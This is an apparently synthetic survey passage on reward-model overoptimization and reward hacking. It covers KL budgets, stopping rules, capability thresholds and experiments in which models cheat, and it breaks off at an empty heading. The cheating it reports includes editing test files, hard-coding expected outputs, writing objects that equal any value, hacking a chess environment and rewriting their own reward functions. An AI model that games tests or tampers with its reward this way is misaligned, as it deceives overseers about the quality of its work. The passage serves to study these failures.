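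Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also searched directly for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model's own text averaged 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. This result is reassuring for Starling, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

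The theorem proves that bad policies exist within any limit on divergence, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, proxy reward and divergence would both grow large. They are more worried about a hard cap on divergence. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme the exploits are. At the cap, it can raise the proxy reward only by making its exploits more extreme and reducing divergence elsewhere. Once the exploits account for most of the proxy reward, lowering the quality of normal answers reduces that reward less than exploiting the proxy less often would. They therefore expect the true reward to end up close to the starting policy's.

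A bounded reward rules out this failure, which is relevant to models trained on automatic checks that only pass or fail an answer. Such a model could still use a common exploit that passes the check. For goals such as trading profits, the true reward may itself be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues warn that capping the reward can then cause other unintended behavior.

### Stopping by the angle between rewards

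A different approach considers how wrong the proxy could be, without using divergence. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) worked with small environments with finitely many states and actions in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is then a linear function of these frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a convex shape with flat faces in many dimensions.

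In this picture each reward function is a direction, and optimizing the proxy moves the policy through the shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. While the policy is inside the shape, both rewards increase if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can go no further in that direction, so it moves along the face instead. The proxy then rises more slowly, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each later face changes the direction again and may cause the true reward to start falling. The fall can therefore be abrupt even though the angle between the proxy and the true reward stays the same.

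The stopping rule follows from two angles. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and let φ be the angle between the policy's current direction and the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the current direction, and it falls once that sum exceeds 90°, or equivalently once cos φ < sin θ. Per unit of distance, the proxy increases at cos φ times its unobstructed rate, so the team should stop when the proxy's rate of increase drops below sin θ times the unobstructed rate. With θ = 30°, the team stops when the rate has halved.

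The rule uses only the proxy, so it is attractive when the true reward is hard to measure. Across 30,400 trials, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. Stopping by the rule prevented the fall in every case, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule is designed to be safe for every true reward within the angle θ, including many that would have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

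The rule requires prior knowledge of the proxy's error. If the team's estimate of θ is too large, training only stops too early. If the estimate is too small, the guarantee fails, and in the worst case the policy performs as badly as it would with no rule. Suppose the team believes θ is 30° when it is really 45°, and the policy turns 50° at a face. The proxy still gains at 64% of its full rate, so training continues, while the true reward may be falling.

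Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle θ from the amount of training data or from a sample of expert judgments. Developers would have to repeat the estimate for a stronger system. An agent with new tools can take actions that the old environment did not contain, and the old estimate does not account for the proxy's errors about those actions. The method also has not been tested on anything like a language model. The largest environments in the trials had 512 states, and the calculation needs the frequencies of all states and actions, which take a lot of computation to approximate in large systems.

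### Penalties in the training of reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, disagree about whether to keep a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning models, reports removing the penalty because the model drifted far even with it, and keeping a copy of the starting model to measure the drift took computing time.

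Other developers kept the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains need penalties of different strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks and a generative reward model with rubrics for general tasks. Its policy therefore trained against several proxies of unequal quality, and no single optimization budget can suit them all.

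*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that removing the penalty makes sense mostly for models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Its own long training runs kept the penalty, but the penalty eventually dominated training and the policy almost stopped improving. Periodically replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy in training solved this.

Such resets keep training going, but the penalty no longer limits the distance from the original model. Suppose a policy moves 4 nats from its reference in each of five stages, a distance of d = 2 per stage, where d is the square root of the divergence. If all five moves go in the same direction, the total distance is 10, which is 100 nats from the original model, though the measured divergence never exceeds 4 nats.

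Experiments that removed the penalty had mixed results:

- In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 53.4% on mathematics tests after standard training with the penalty and 54.0% without it.
- In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster at first without the penalty. Its reasoning scores later declined, and it did worse on general benchmarks throughout.
- In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a model with a trillion parameters, removing the penalty made training collapse. The software that generated answers and the software that computed updates assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same text, and the reward eventually crashed.

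The last result is a reason not to infer from the first that the penalty is unnecessary. But the models, algorithms and tasks all differed, so model size may not explain the different results.

These experiments mostly concern stability and forgetting. Choosing the coefficient that gives the smoothest run or the best score on mathematics tests does not identify the point at which a proxy stops tracking what people want. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that divergence grew gradually while the overall reward rose steadily during the training of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Healthy runs show this pattern, but overoptimized runs can show it too.

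Fixed settings may not suit even a single model for a whole training run. *LLMZero* (2026) used language model agents to search for training strategies that change settings between stages. In the best strategies for four tasks, the KL coefficient changed at 12 of 13 transitions, more often than any other setting. On three of the tasks, it both rose and fell.

In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on transfer between model sizes. They tuned settings mostly on models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, then used the best ones to train models with 7 to 14 billion. In one check, they trained a small and a large Qwen model with five combinations of settings. The combinations ranked in the same order on both models, except for one neighboring pair.

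The KL coefficient transferred better than influential settings such as the learning rate, but only because changing it made little difference to the small model's accuracy. The search covered only weak penalties, from 0.0005 to 0.005. Learning rates above 0.000005 could work well on the small model but cause the large one to overfit.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions and did not look for reward hacking. They caution that open-ended tasks, where rewards are more subjective, may behave differently. Their results support using a small model to choose efficient training settings, but don't show that a limit that prevents overoptimization in the small model will also prevent it in the large one.

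### Moving the stopping point

A team need not keep the limit it used for a weaker model. This point came up in the LessWrong discussion of *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Zvi Mowshowitz expected that large enough advances in capability would break the desired alignment properties under all known techniques. One commenter disagreed, saying that techniques developed on weaker systems usually work better on stronger ones. A second commenter replied that overoptimization provides counterexamples, because training for a fixed duration clearly gives worse results in realistic cases as systems become more capable. This second commenter thought a team would probably do better on most tasks if it varied the stopping point as models improved.

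The worked example supports both parts of that reply. With β = 0.5, the old budget lowers the stronger model's score by 1.7 points, while stopping at 7.4 nats raises it by 1.4. The weaker model gained 3.1 points, so the stronger model, stopped at 7.4 nats, finishes ahead if it starts more than 1.7 points higher. In the 2022 experiment, the larger policy started higher and gained less.

To move the stopping point, the team has to find the new peak in true reward, which it cannot identify from the training reward. If the team can measure true reward on the stronger model, a gradual decline makes the peak easy to find, because the team can train past it, notice the fall and return to an earlier checkpoint.

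Average scores are less useful for detecting rare, serious failures. If training raises the rate of a harmful output from one in a million to one in a hundred, the average barely changes. Without a reliable test, the team has to calculate the optimization limit for the stronger model. The formula by Aouad and colleagues adjusts a budget for the number of human comparisons, but it contains no term for a policy that has become better at finding flaws.

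### Retraining the reward model

The other remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons as training goes on. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would imply. Divide a total distance d into k equal rounds. If each round follows the original curve, it gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together gain

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the true reward. In the worked example, with β = 0.5 and the old budget of 106 nats, the true reward ends 1.7 points below its starting value after one round. It would end 1.9 points above that value after two rounds and 5.4 above after four. The total distance that maximizes the true reward also becomes k times as large.

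Gao and colleagues state that the formula assumes distances add up from round to round and that α and β stay the same. They expect it to break down once the rounds become too short, because otherwise enough retraining would produce unlimited gains. The benefit of retraining comes entirely from the β term, so retraining does not reduce the loss from random noise in the proxy, which they associate with α.

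If β rises between rounds, for instance because the policy has become better at exploiting reward models, much of the benefit disappears. If β is 0.5 in the first of two rounds and 0.7 in the second, the first round gains 0.9 points and the second loses 0.8. The net gain is 0.1 points, compared with the 1.9 that the formula predicts.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* later tested repeated retraining with simulated preferences. Overoptimization tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, which is better than constant coefficients would imply. The gains also shrank from round to round. Policies that overoptimized in an early round often failed to recover later unless each round restarted from the original policy, which limited how far optimization could go. The experiment did not make the policy more capable between rounds,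 so it did not test what happens when a developer moves to a stronger model.

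## Failures that appear only above a capability threshold

A team can move a stopping point or retrain a reward model only after it has measured a failure. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases where small policies showed little sign of a problem, but above a certain network size the policy switched to a different strategy and the true reward fell sharply. They called these shifts phase transitions.

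### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained policies on each, and scored the policies by the true reward. They varied the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment.

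| Environment | True objective | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Penalizes acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Same | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, sharply |
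| COVID-19 | Low health, economic and political costs | Penalizes health costs too little | No |
| COVID-19 | Same | Ignores political costs | Yes, sharply |
| Riverraid | Many points, smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Same | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Low expected cost to the patient | Rewards low health risk instead | Yes, but not sharply |

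In the best-known case, cars on a ramp try to join a highway, and a policy that controls the acceleration of some of them is rewarded for average speed. Small policies let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Large policies stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway traffic no longer had to slow down, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped cars never joined the highway.

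A proxy that rewards average speed can favor keeping a car stopped on the ramp. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the last car merges, all 21 travel at 20 meters per second. If it stays stopped, the other 20 travel at 22, and the average over all 21 is about 21. The proxy improves by about 5%, but the car on the ramp never finishes its commute. A team that had trained only small policies would have seen sensible merging and no decline from which to set a limit.

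The other failures are less clear-cut. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger policies tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it included the political harm of imposing restrictions while the public saw few signs of infection. In the insulin task, larger policies lowered the patient's health risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. These results count as failures only if one accepts the researchers' choice of true reward. In Riverraid, larger policies trained with the shooting penalty flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so the flaw in the reward did no harm. Some policies did exploit a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level.

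Network size was only one measure of capability. In Riverraid, under the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, larger networks had not lowered the true reward, but longer training eventually did. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. A team that tested a proxy only across model sizes could therefore miss a failure that appears with longer training or better tools.

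Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were simply bad measures. They computed the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy, early in training and again at its highest proxy score. The correlation fell during training but mostly stayed strongly positive, even where reward hacking occurred. Only the proxy that rewarded average speed in the merging case had a negative correlation, so this check might have caught the most famous example but would have missed most of the others. It also cannot detect strategies that the policy doesn't already use.

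These were small control networks trained from scratch. In the merging case, the policy the researchers treated as trustworthy had a single hidden layer of four units. The experiment shows that thresholds can occur under ordinary-looking proxies, but not where they lie for language models.

### Looking for warning signs in behavior

In real traffic or a real epidemic, developers may see the true reward rarely or never. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector could recognize problematic policies without it. They collected 74 policies for five tasks, and one of the researchers labeled each as acceptable or problematic by its true reward. The detector compared each policy with a trusted policy of small to medium size, and rated it more suspicious the more differently the two would act in the same situations.

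Pan and colleagues tried two measures of difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, and summarized each by its mean or its range over a run. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%.

| Task | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
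|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, average speed | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political costs ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Both mean-based detectors did little better than guessing on the policies that stopped their cars. The range-based detector did better there but worse on a different merging task, so a developer who does not know which failure to expect cannot choose between the two types. The samples were also tiny. The first task had seven problematic and three acceptable policies, which make 21 pairs, so the gap between 81.0% and 76.2% comes from a single pair.

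The approach shares a more basic difficulty with KL budgets. A policy can differ from a trusted one because it is worse or because it is better, and developers train larger models hoping they will be better. Pan and colleagues add that a detector must withstand attempts to fool it if developers train policies against it.

A threshold can arise because the system becomes capable of a bad strategy that scores better, because an exploit becomes likely enough for training to find and reinforce it, or because weakening the evaluation becomes advantageous. The chances of early warning differ between these cases.

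### A better-scoring strategy comes within reach

Training favors the strategy that earns the most proxy reward among those the policy can carry out. Suppose that at capability c, honest work earns 10 + 2c points on both the proxy and the true reward, while an exploit earns 4c points on the proxy and nothing on the true reward. Honest work scores higher on the proxy until c = 5. At c = 4.9, the policy works honestly and earns 19.8 points on both measures. At c = 5.1, it uses the exploit and earns 20.4 points on the proxy and none on the true reward.

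Neither strategy changed suddenly. The proxy score rises through the threshold without a jump, and only its slope increases. In the transitions that Pan and colleagues observed, the proxy reward rose rapidly, as it would if the exploit had been completely out of reach before. A rapid rise is a clue to an exploit, but a real improvement can look the same.

The weaker policy's behavior gives no warning in this example, even though the exploit would already have earned it 19.6 points. A team could find the danger by calculating what the exploit would score, but only if someone had thought of that strategy. For the merging task, the team could have simulated a stopped car and seen the average speed go up.

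Stopping a car does not seem harder than merging, so the small traffic policies may have been able to stop but never learned that doing so increased their reward. The experiment does not show whether this is the case.

### Finding a rare exploit

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a policy tries. If each rollout, meaning one attempt at a task, has an independent chance p of containing an exploit, the chance that at least one of N rollouts contains it is

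1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva recorded 325 training runs in *SimHack* (2026), averaging about 60,000 rollouts each. In these runs, using more rollouts per problem could make hacking start earlier.

| Chance per rollout | Chance that 60,000 rollouts include the exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |

If each new model is ten times as likely as the previous one to try the exploit, discovery goes from very unlikely to nearly certain in three generations. Before training, a test of 1,000 outputs from the last of these models would still have only a 10% chance of showing the exploit.

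The threshold depends on the number of rollouts and the instructions as well as the model. Ten times as many rollouts have the same effect as a tenfold higher chance of failure per rollout. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks.

In principle, a developer could estimate p and compare it with the planned number of rollouts. EleutherAI tried to estimate the rates of rare exploits in coding tasks by starting the model off with reasoning that made an exploit more likely, then correcting for how improbable that reasoning was. Early in training, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At the first checkpoint, the method gave a rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. In a run of 60,000 rollouts, the chance of discovering an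 exploit would be 0.02% at the first rate, while discovery would be practically certain at the second. Most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that didn't mention cheating, and the method had not sampled such reasoning.

Training must also reinforce an exploit once it appears. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts on the same problem. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation. If rollouts simply pass or fail and a fraction q of them pass, each passing rollout gets a weight of

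√((1 − q)/q)

If one of eight rollouts passes by cheating and the rest fail, the cheating rollout gets a weight of 2.6. Its weight drops to 0.8 if four others pass honestly, and if all eight pass, every weight is zero. A single exploit is therefore reinforced much more strongly on problems that the model cannot yet solve.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how quickly training amplifies rare behavior. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.6% of stories at the start and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 48% when the run ended at step 100.

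The company concludes that no hack is too rare for training to exploit, but its experiment tested only words that the model was almost certain to use early in training. With 128 rollouts per step, a word that appears in 0.16% of stories turns up about once every five steps. An exploit with a one-in-10-million chance per story, which the experiment did not include, would almost never turn up in a run of that length.

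After a model discovers an exploit, its use of the exploit can rise quickly or slowly. In related Prime Intellect runs with a different hidden word, the share of outputs containing the word rose from almost none to about half in roughly 20 steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that learned to exploit biased graders. The exploitation grew gradually, so the researchers gave a range of steps for its onset as well as a single reference step. Teams that check outputs throughout training have a better chance of catching a slow rise.

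Models can discover an exploit without further training. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. The solution was in a hidden file. The models often played several games before they first read it, and after that they almost always cheated again. A one-game test would have missed much of this cheating.

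### How earlier training plants an exploit

Earlier training can make an exploit common enough to find. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that involved combining a set of numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the solution file and the test file. Passing the test earned the proxy reward, while the true reward required a correct answer to the original puzzle. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one model changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Another rewrote the test so that every answer passed.

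When the team trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated. But during the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat. In the final evaluation, it cheated on 96% of puzzles when it always chose the most likely next token, and on 85% with ordinary random sampling.

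The team also repeated the same reinforcement learning without the cheating examples, and cheating stayed near zero. The cheating therefore depended on those examples, which were only about one in 80. They also seem to have shaped how the model cheated. The fine-tuned model almost always tampered with the test, as o4-mini sometimes had, while a model that discovered cheating on its own changed the puzzle.

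The results only partly fit a size threshold. After the same fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% cheating, while Qwen3-8B peaked at between 80% and 90%. But Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached about 60% without any cheating examples, while its 7-billion-parameter relative did not. The team also used different training methods for different sizes. They updated all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the larger ones.

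How well the small models resisted also depended on the number of bad examples. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% when trained on 2,000 examples, of which 5% to 20% showed cheating, but had stayed below 20% with the original 1.2%. A developer who tested the original data only on this model would have badly underestimated its effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Other evidence on language model size is thin. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, report a threshold-like rise in hacking from 8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 48% at 7 billion, but they tested no sizes in between, so it is unclear how sudden the rise was. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer a general effect of scale from hacking rates across models, because training, prompting, architecture and tasks also differ.

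### When weakening the evaluation pays

A capable model might also score higher by making its work harder to judge. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, while the evaluation measures only some of them. They prove, under their assumptions, that an agent that responds to the evaluation misallocates its effort and does worse by the developer's standards than it could. In their conjecture about capability, the agent can also put effort into outputs that the evaluation cannot assess accurately.

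Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent puts all its effort into the work until its capability passes a critical level, B*, after which it also spends effort on degrading the evaluation. When the agent has little effort to spend, each extra unit of work is worth a great deal. That value shrinks as the agent becomes able to do more, until degrading the evaluation brings a better return.

In a simple version, w units of work earn √w points, and each unit of effort spent on degrading the evaluation earns 0.05 points. The hundredth unit of work adds about 0.05 points, so the threshold B* is 100. An agent with 90 units of effort puts them all into work, one with 110 spends 10 on degrading the evaluation, and one with 200 spends 100. The behavior is absent below the threshold but starts small above it, which gives the developer some chance to notice it.

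The result changes if the agent must first give up 5 points to learn how the evaluation works. Degrading the evaluation then benefits the agent only if it has more than 400 units, because at exactly 400 it earns 20 points either way. Just above 400, its best choice jumps from spending nothing on degrading the evaluation to spending about 300 units. A developer who tested agents with up to 399 units would see no sign of the problem.

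Wang and Huang's argument suggests that the two returns must cross somewhere. For there to be a single threshold, the net benefit of degrading the evaluation must also keep rising with capability, which they have not verified in general. Otherwise, the agent might start degrading the evaluation, stop, and start again as its capability grows. They also assume that the evaluation never covers more as the agent becomes more capable, which they call plausible but not undeniable. A second conjecture, that more capability can leave the developer worse off just above B*, requires a sufficiently sharp transition, and the example without a fixed cost shows that a threshold can exist without one.

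Experiments have not tested the conjecture directly. The closest evidence concerns models that tamper with their reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function in less than 1% of cases, although they had not been trained to do so. This shows that models can tamper with an evaluation, but according to the review, such training may not arise naturally. The result also does not identify the capability level at which tampering becomes advantageous.

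### Jumps that come from the measure

An apparent jump may also come from the chosen measure rather than the behavior. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised this objection to reports of abilities that emerge suddenly in larger language models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains that a smoothly rising probability can look like a jump if a test counts only complete successes. Suppose an exploit requires ten steps to all work. As the reliability of each step rises from 70% to 90% to 98%, the exploit's success rate rises from 3% to 35% to 82%. Evidence on the wider dispute is mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that a tipping point remained under continuous measures, whereas the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-evaluation of thousands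 of models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The objection has less force against the traffic experiment, because commute time is a continuous measure and the cars visibly stopped merging. But even when a jump comes only from the measure, it surprises a developer who watches only completed exploits, because the count stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Tracking each step separately would have given earlier warning, but only to a developer who already knew which exploit to look for.

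## Whether more capable models exploit rewards more or less

A team that reuses a limit on a stronger model needs to know at least whether it is likely to be too strict or too loose. That depends on whether stronger models exploit the same reward less or more. Earlier evidence was mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had almost no effect, while Pan and colleagues often saw true reward fall as networks grew. Newer experiments with language models also disagree, partly because they measure different things.

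### Evidence that stronger models cheat less

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the features, for example in a database query that joins two tables, groups the result and filters it. The written specification required these combinations, so a sound program should pass both sets of tests. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

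Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as general capability rose, though even the strongest models still had one. The gap was larger for longer programs, with its 90th percentile rising by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The fit was loose (R² = 0.21), since some short programs have awkward interactions between features and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

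Much of this gap comes from poor engineering rather than cheating. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for each feature did not share information with the rest. Zhao and colleagues do not count that as deliberate. Deliberate exploits were rare, but one agent that was supposed to write a C compiler stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search procedure did not select it because its visible score was lower. SpecBench is therefore good evidence that stronger models write programs that work better in use, and weaker evidence that they are less likely to cheat. The models also came from different developers,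 so capability was not the only difference between them.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained four sizes of one model family, Qwen3-VL, to respond to questions paired with images, answering harmless requests and refusing risky ones. A poor reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favored refusing. A better one also compared the answer's keywords with a reference answer. They used a 235-billion-parameter model to judge which outputs exploited the reward, and whether each was better or worse than that of a baseline model without reinforcement learning.

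| Parameters | Hacking under the poor reward | Hacking under the better reward | Outputs worse than baseline under the better reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

The hacking rate fell with each increase in model size, but under the poor reward nearly all of the drop came below 8 billion parameters. From 2 to 8 billion, the rate fell by a factor of about 2.2. A team that expected the same reduction from 8 to 32 billion would have predicted a rate of about 9%, half the true figure.

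A lower hacking rate did not make the poor reward usable either. At 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of outputs were still worse than the baseline's. In the 2-billion-parameter run, quality fell steadily as the reward rose, so there was no good point at which to stop training. Under the better reward, average quality improved at every size, although between a quarter and two fifths of outputs got worse.

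The ranking of the rewards by how much hacking they produced did stay the same from small models to large ones. Yao and colleagues tried a third reward, which gave extra credit for visual evidence but checked for it only by keyword. At all four model sizes, it produced more hacking than the better reward and less than the poor one. A team that tested the three rewards on the smallest model would have picked the right one for the largest, but would have been wrong about how much hacking to expect.

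The training algorithm could change the direction of the trend. In a stress test with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away a point for anything else. With the DAPO algorithm, hacking fell from 67.2% to 45.5% as model size increased. With RLOO, hacking stayed at 67% to 68%, and the share of harmless questions that the model handled worse than the baseline rose from 79.5% to 86.1%.

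*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) offers an explanation for why weak models hack. The team trained models to write fast programs for graphics chips. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. When a model cannot write a correct program, copies may be the only attempts that earn any reward, so training strongly reinforces copying. The team switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which still found shortcuts, but subtler ones. On tasks that called for merging several operations into one program, it merged the easy operations and left the ones that needed more computation to an existing library. The paper reports no hacking rates, and the two models had different origins, so the case illustrates a mechanism but does not measure how hacking changes with capability.

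### Evidence that stronger models cheat more

In *SpecBench* and *Kevin*, a good enough model can succeed honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made that impossible in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. For instance, one test requires the answer 3 where the correct count is 2. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any program that passed had cheated.

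Among eight models, the more capable ones generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of the tasks drawn from real software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were exceptions, cheating less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a chess experiment by Palisade Research with a similar design, in which models had to win against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36%.

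Part of the rise in cheating on *ImpossibleBench* may reflect skill rather than willingness. The benchmark counts an attempt to cheat only when the program passes the tests. A weak model that tries to fool the tests but writes broken code scores zero, the same as a model that refuses to cheat. The distinction may not matter much to a developer worried about damage, but it matters for prediction, because a model that already tries to cheat and fails will probably succeed once it becomes more competent.

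The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models mostly edited the test files, which a developer can prevent by making the files read-only. GPT-5 and o3 also used two methods that read-only files do not prevent. They wrote objects that compare as equal to any value, and functions that counted how often a test had called them and changed their output based on the count.

### How both trends can be true

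A simple model reconciles most of these results. Suppose a model tries each task honestly and looks for an exploit only if it fails. Let h be the share of tasks it can do honestly, and c the chance that it finds and uses a working exploit on a task it cannot do. It then cheats on a share

(1 − h) · c

of all tasks. Greater capability lowers the first factor and tends to raise the second. With invented numbers:

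| Model | h | c | Cheating on ordinary tasks | Cheating on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Strong | 90% | 90% | 9% | 90% |

On impossible tasks, where h is zero, cheating keeps rising as models become more capable. On ordinary tasks it rises and then falls, so a team that compared only the weak and medium models would conclude that capability makes the problem worse, while a team that compared only the medium and strong models would conclude the opposite.

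The fall in cheating also depends on keeping the tasks the same, which developers rarely do because they build stronger models to give them harder work. If the strong model moves to a harder set and can do only half the tasks, it cheats on 45% of the set, more than either of the other models did on the ordinary set. The effect of task length in SpecBench is consistent with this, though the gap SpecBench measures also includes honest mistakes.

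There is some direct evidence that failure prompts cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, average cheating on the contradictory software tasks rose from 33% to 38%. But models also cheat when they are not stuck, because an exploit can score better than honest work. The stopped cars did so in the traffic experiment, and the lookup-table compiler outscored a real compiler that already existed.

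The exploit rate c also depends on training and circumstances, sometimes far more than on capability. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. On short coding problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. On longer software tasks, a similar change of prompt lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%, while letting the model hand the task to a human lowered it to 9%.

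Instructions can also backfire. Kouremetis (2026, *Every Model Cheats*) tested 22 frontier models on 23 hacking challenges and found that explicit warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four models. Other agents' behavior can matter even more. In experiments with six frontier models, Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) found that 33% of agents cheated when their team's shared record was empty, and 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A limit based on agents working alone would not account for this increase.

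### What a ranking of released models measures

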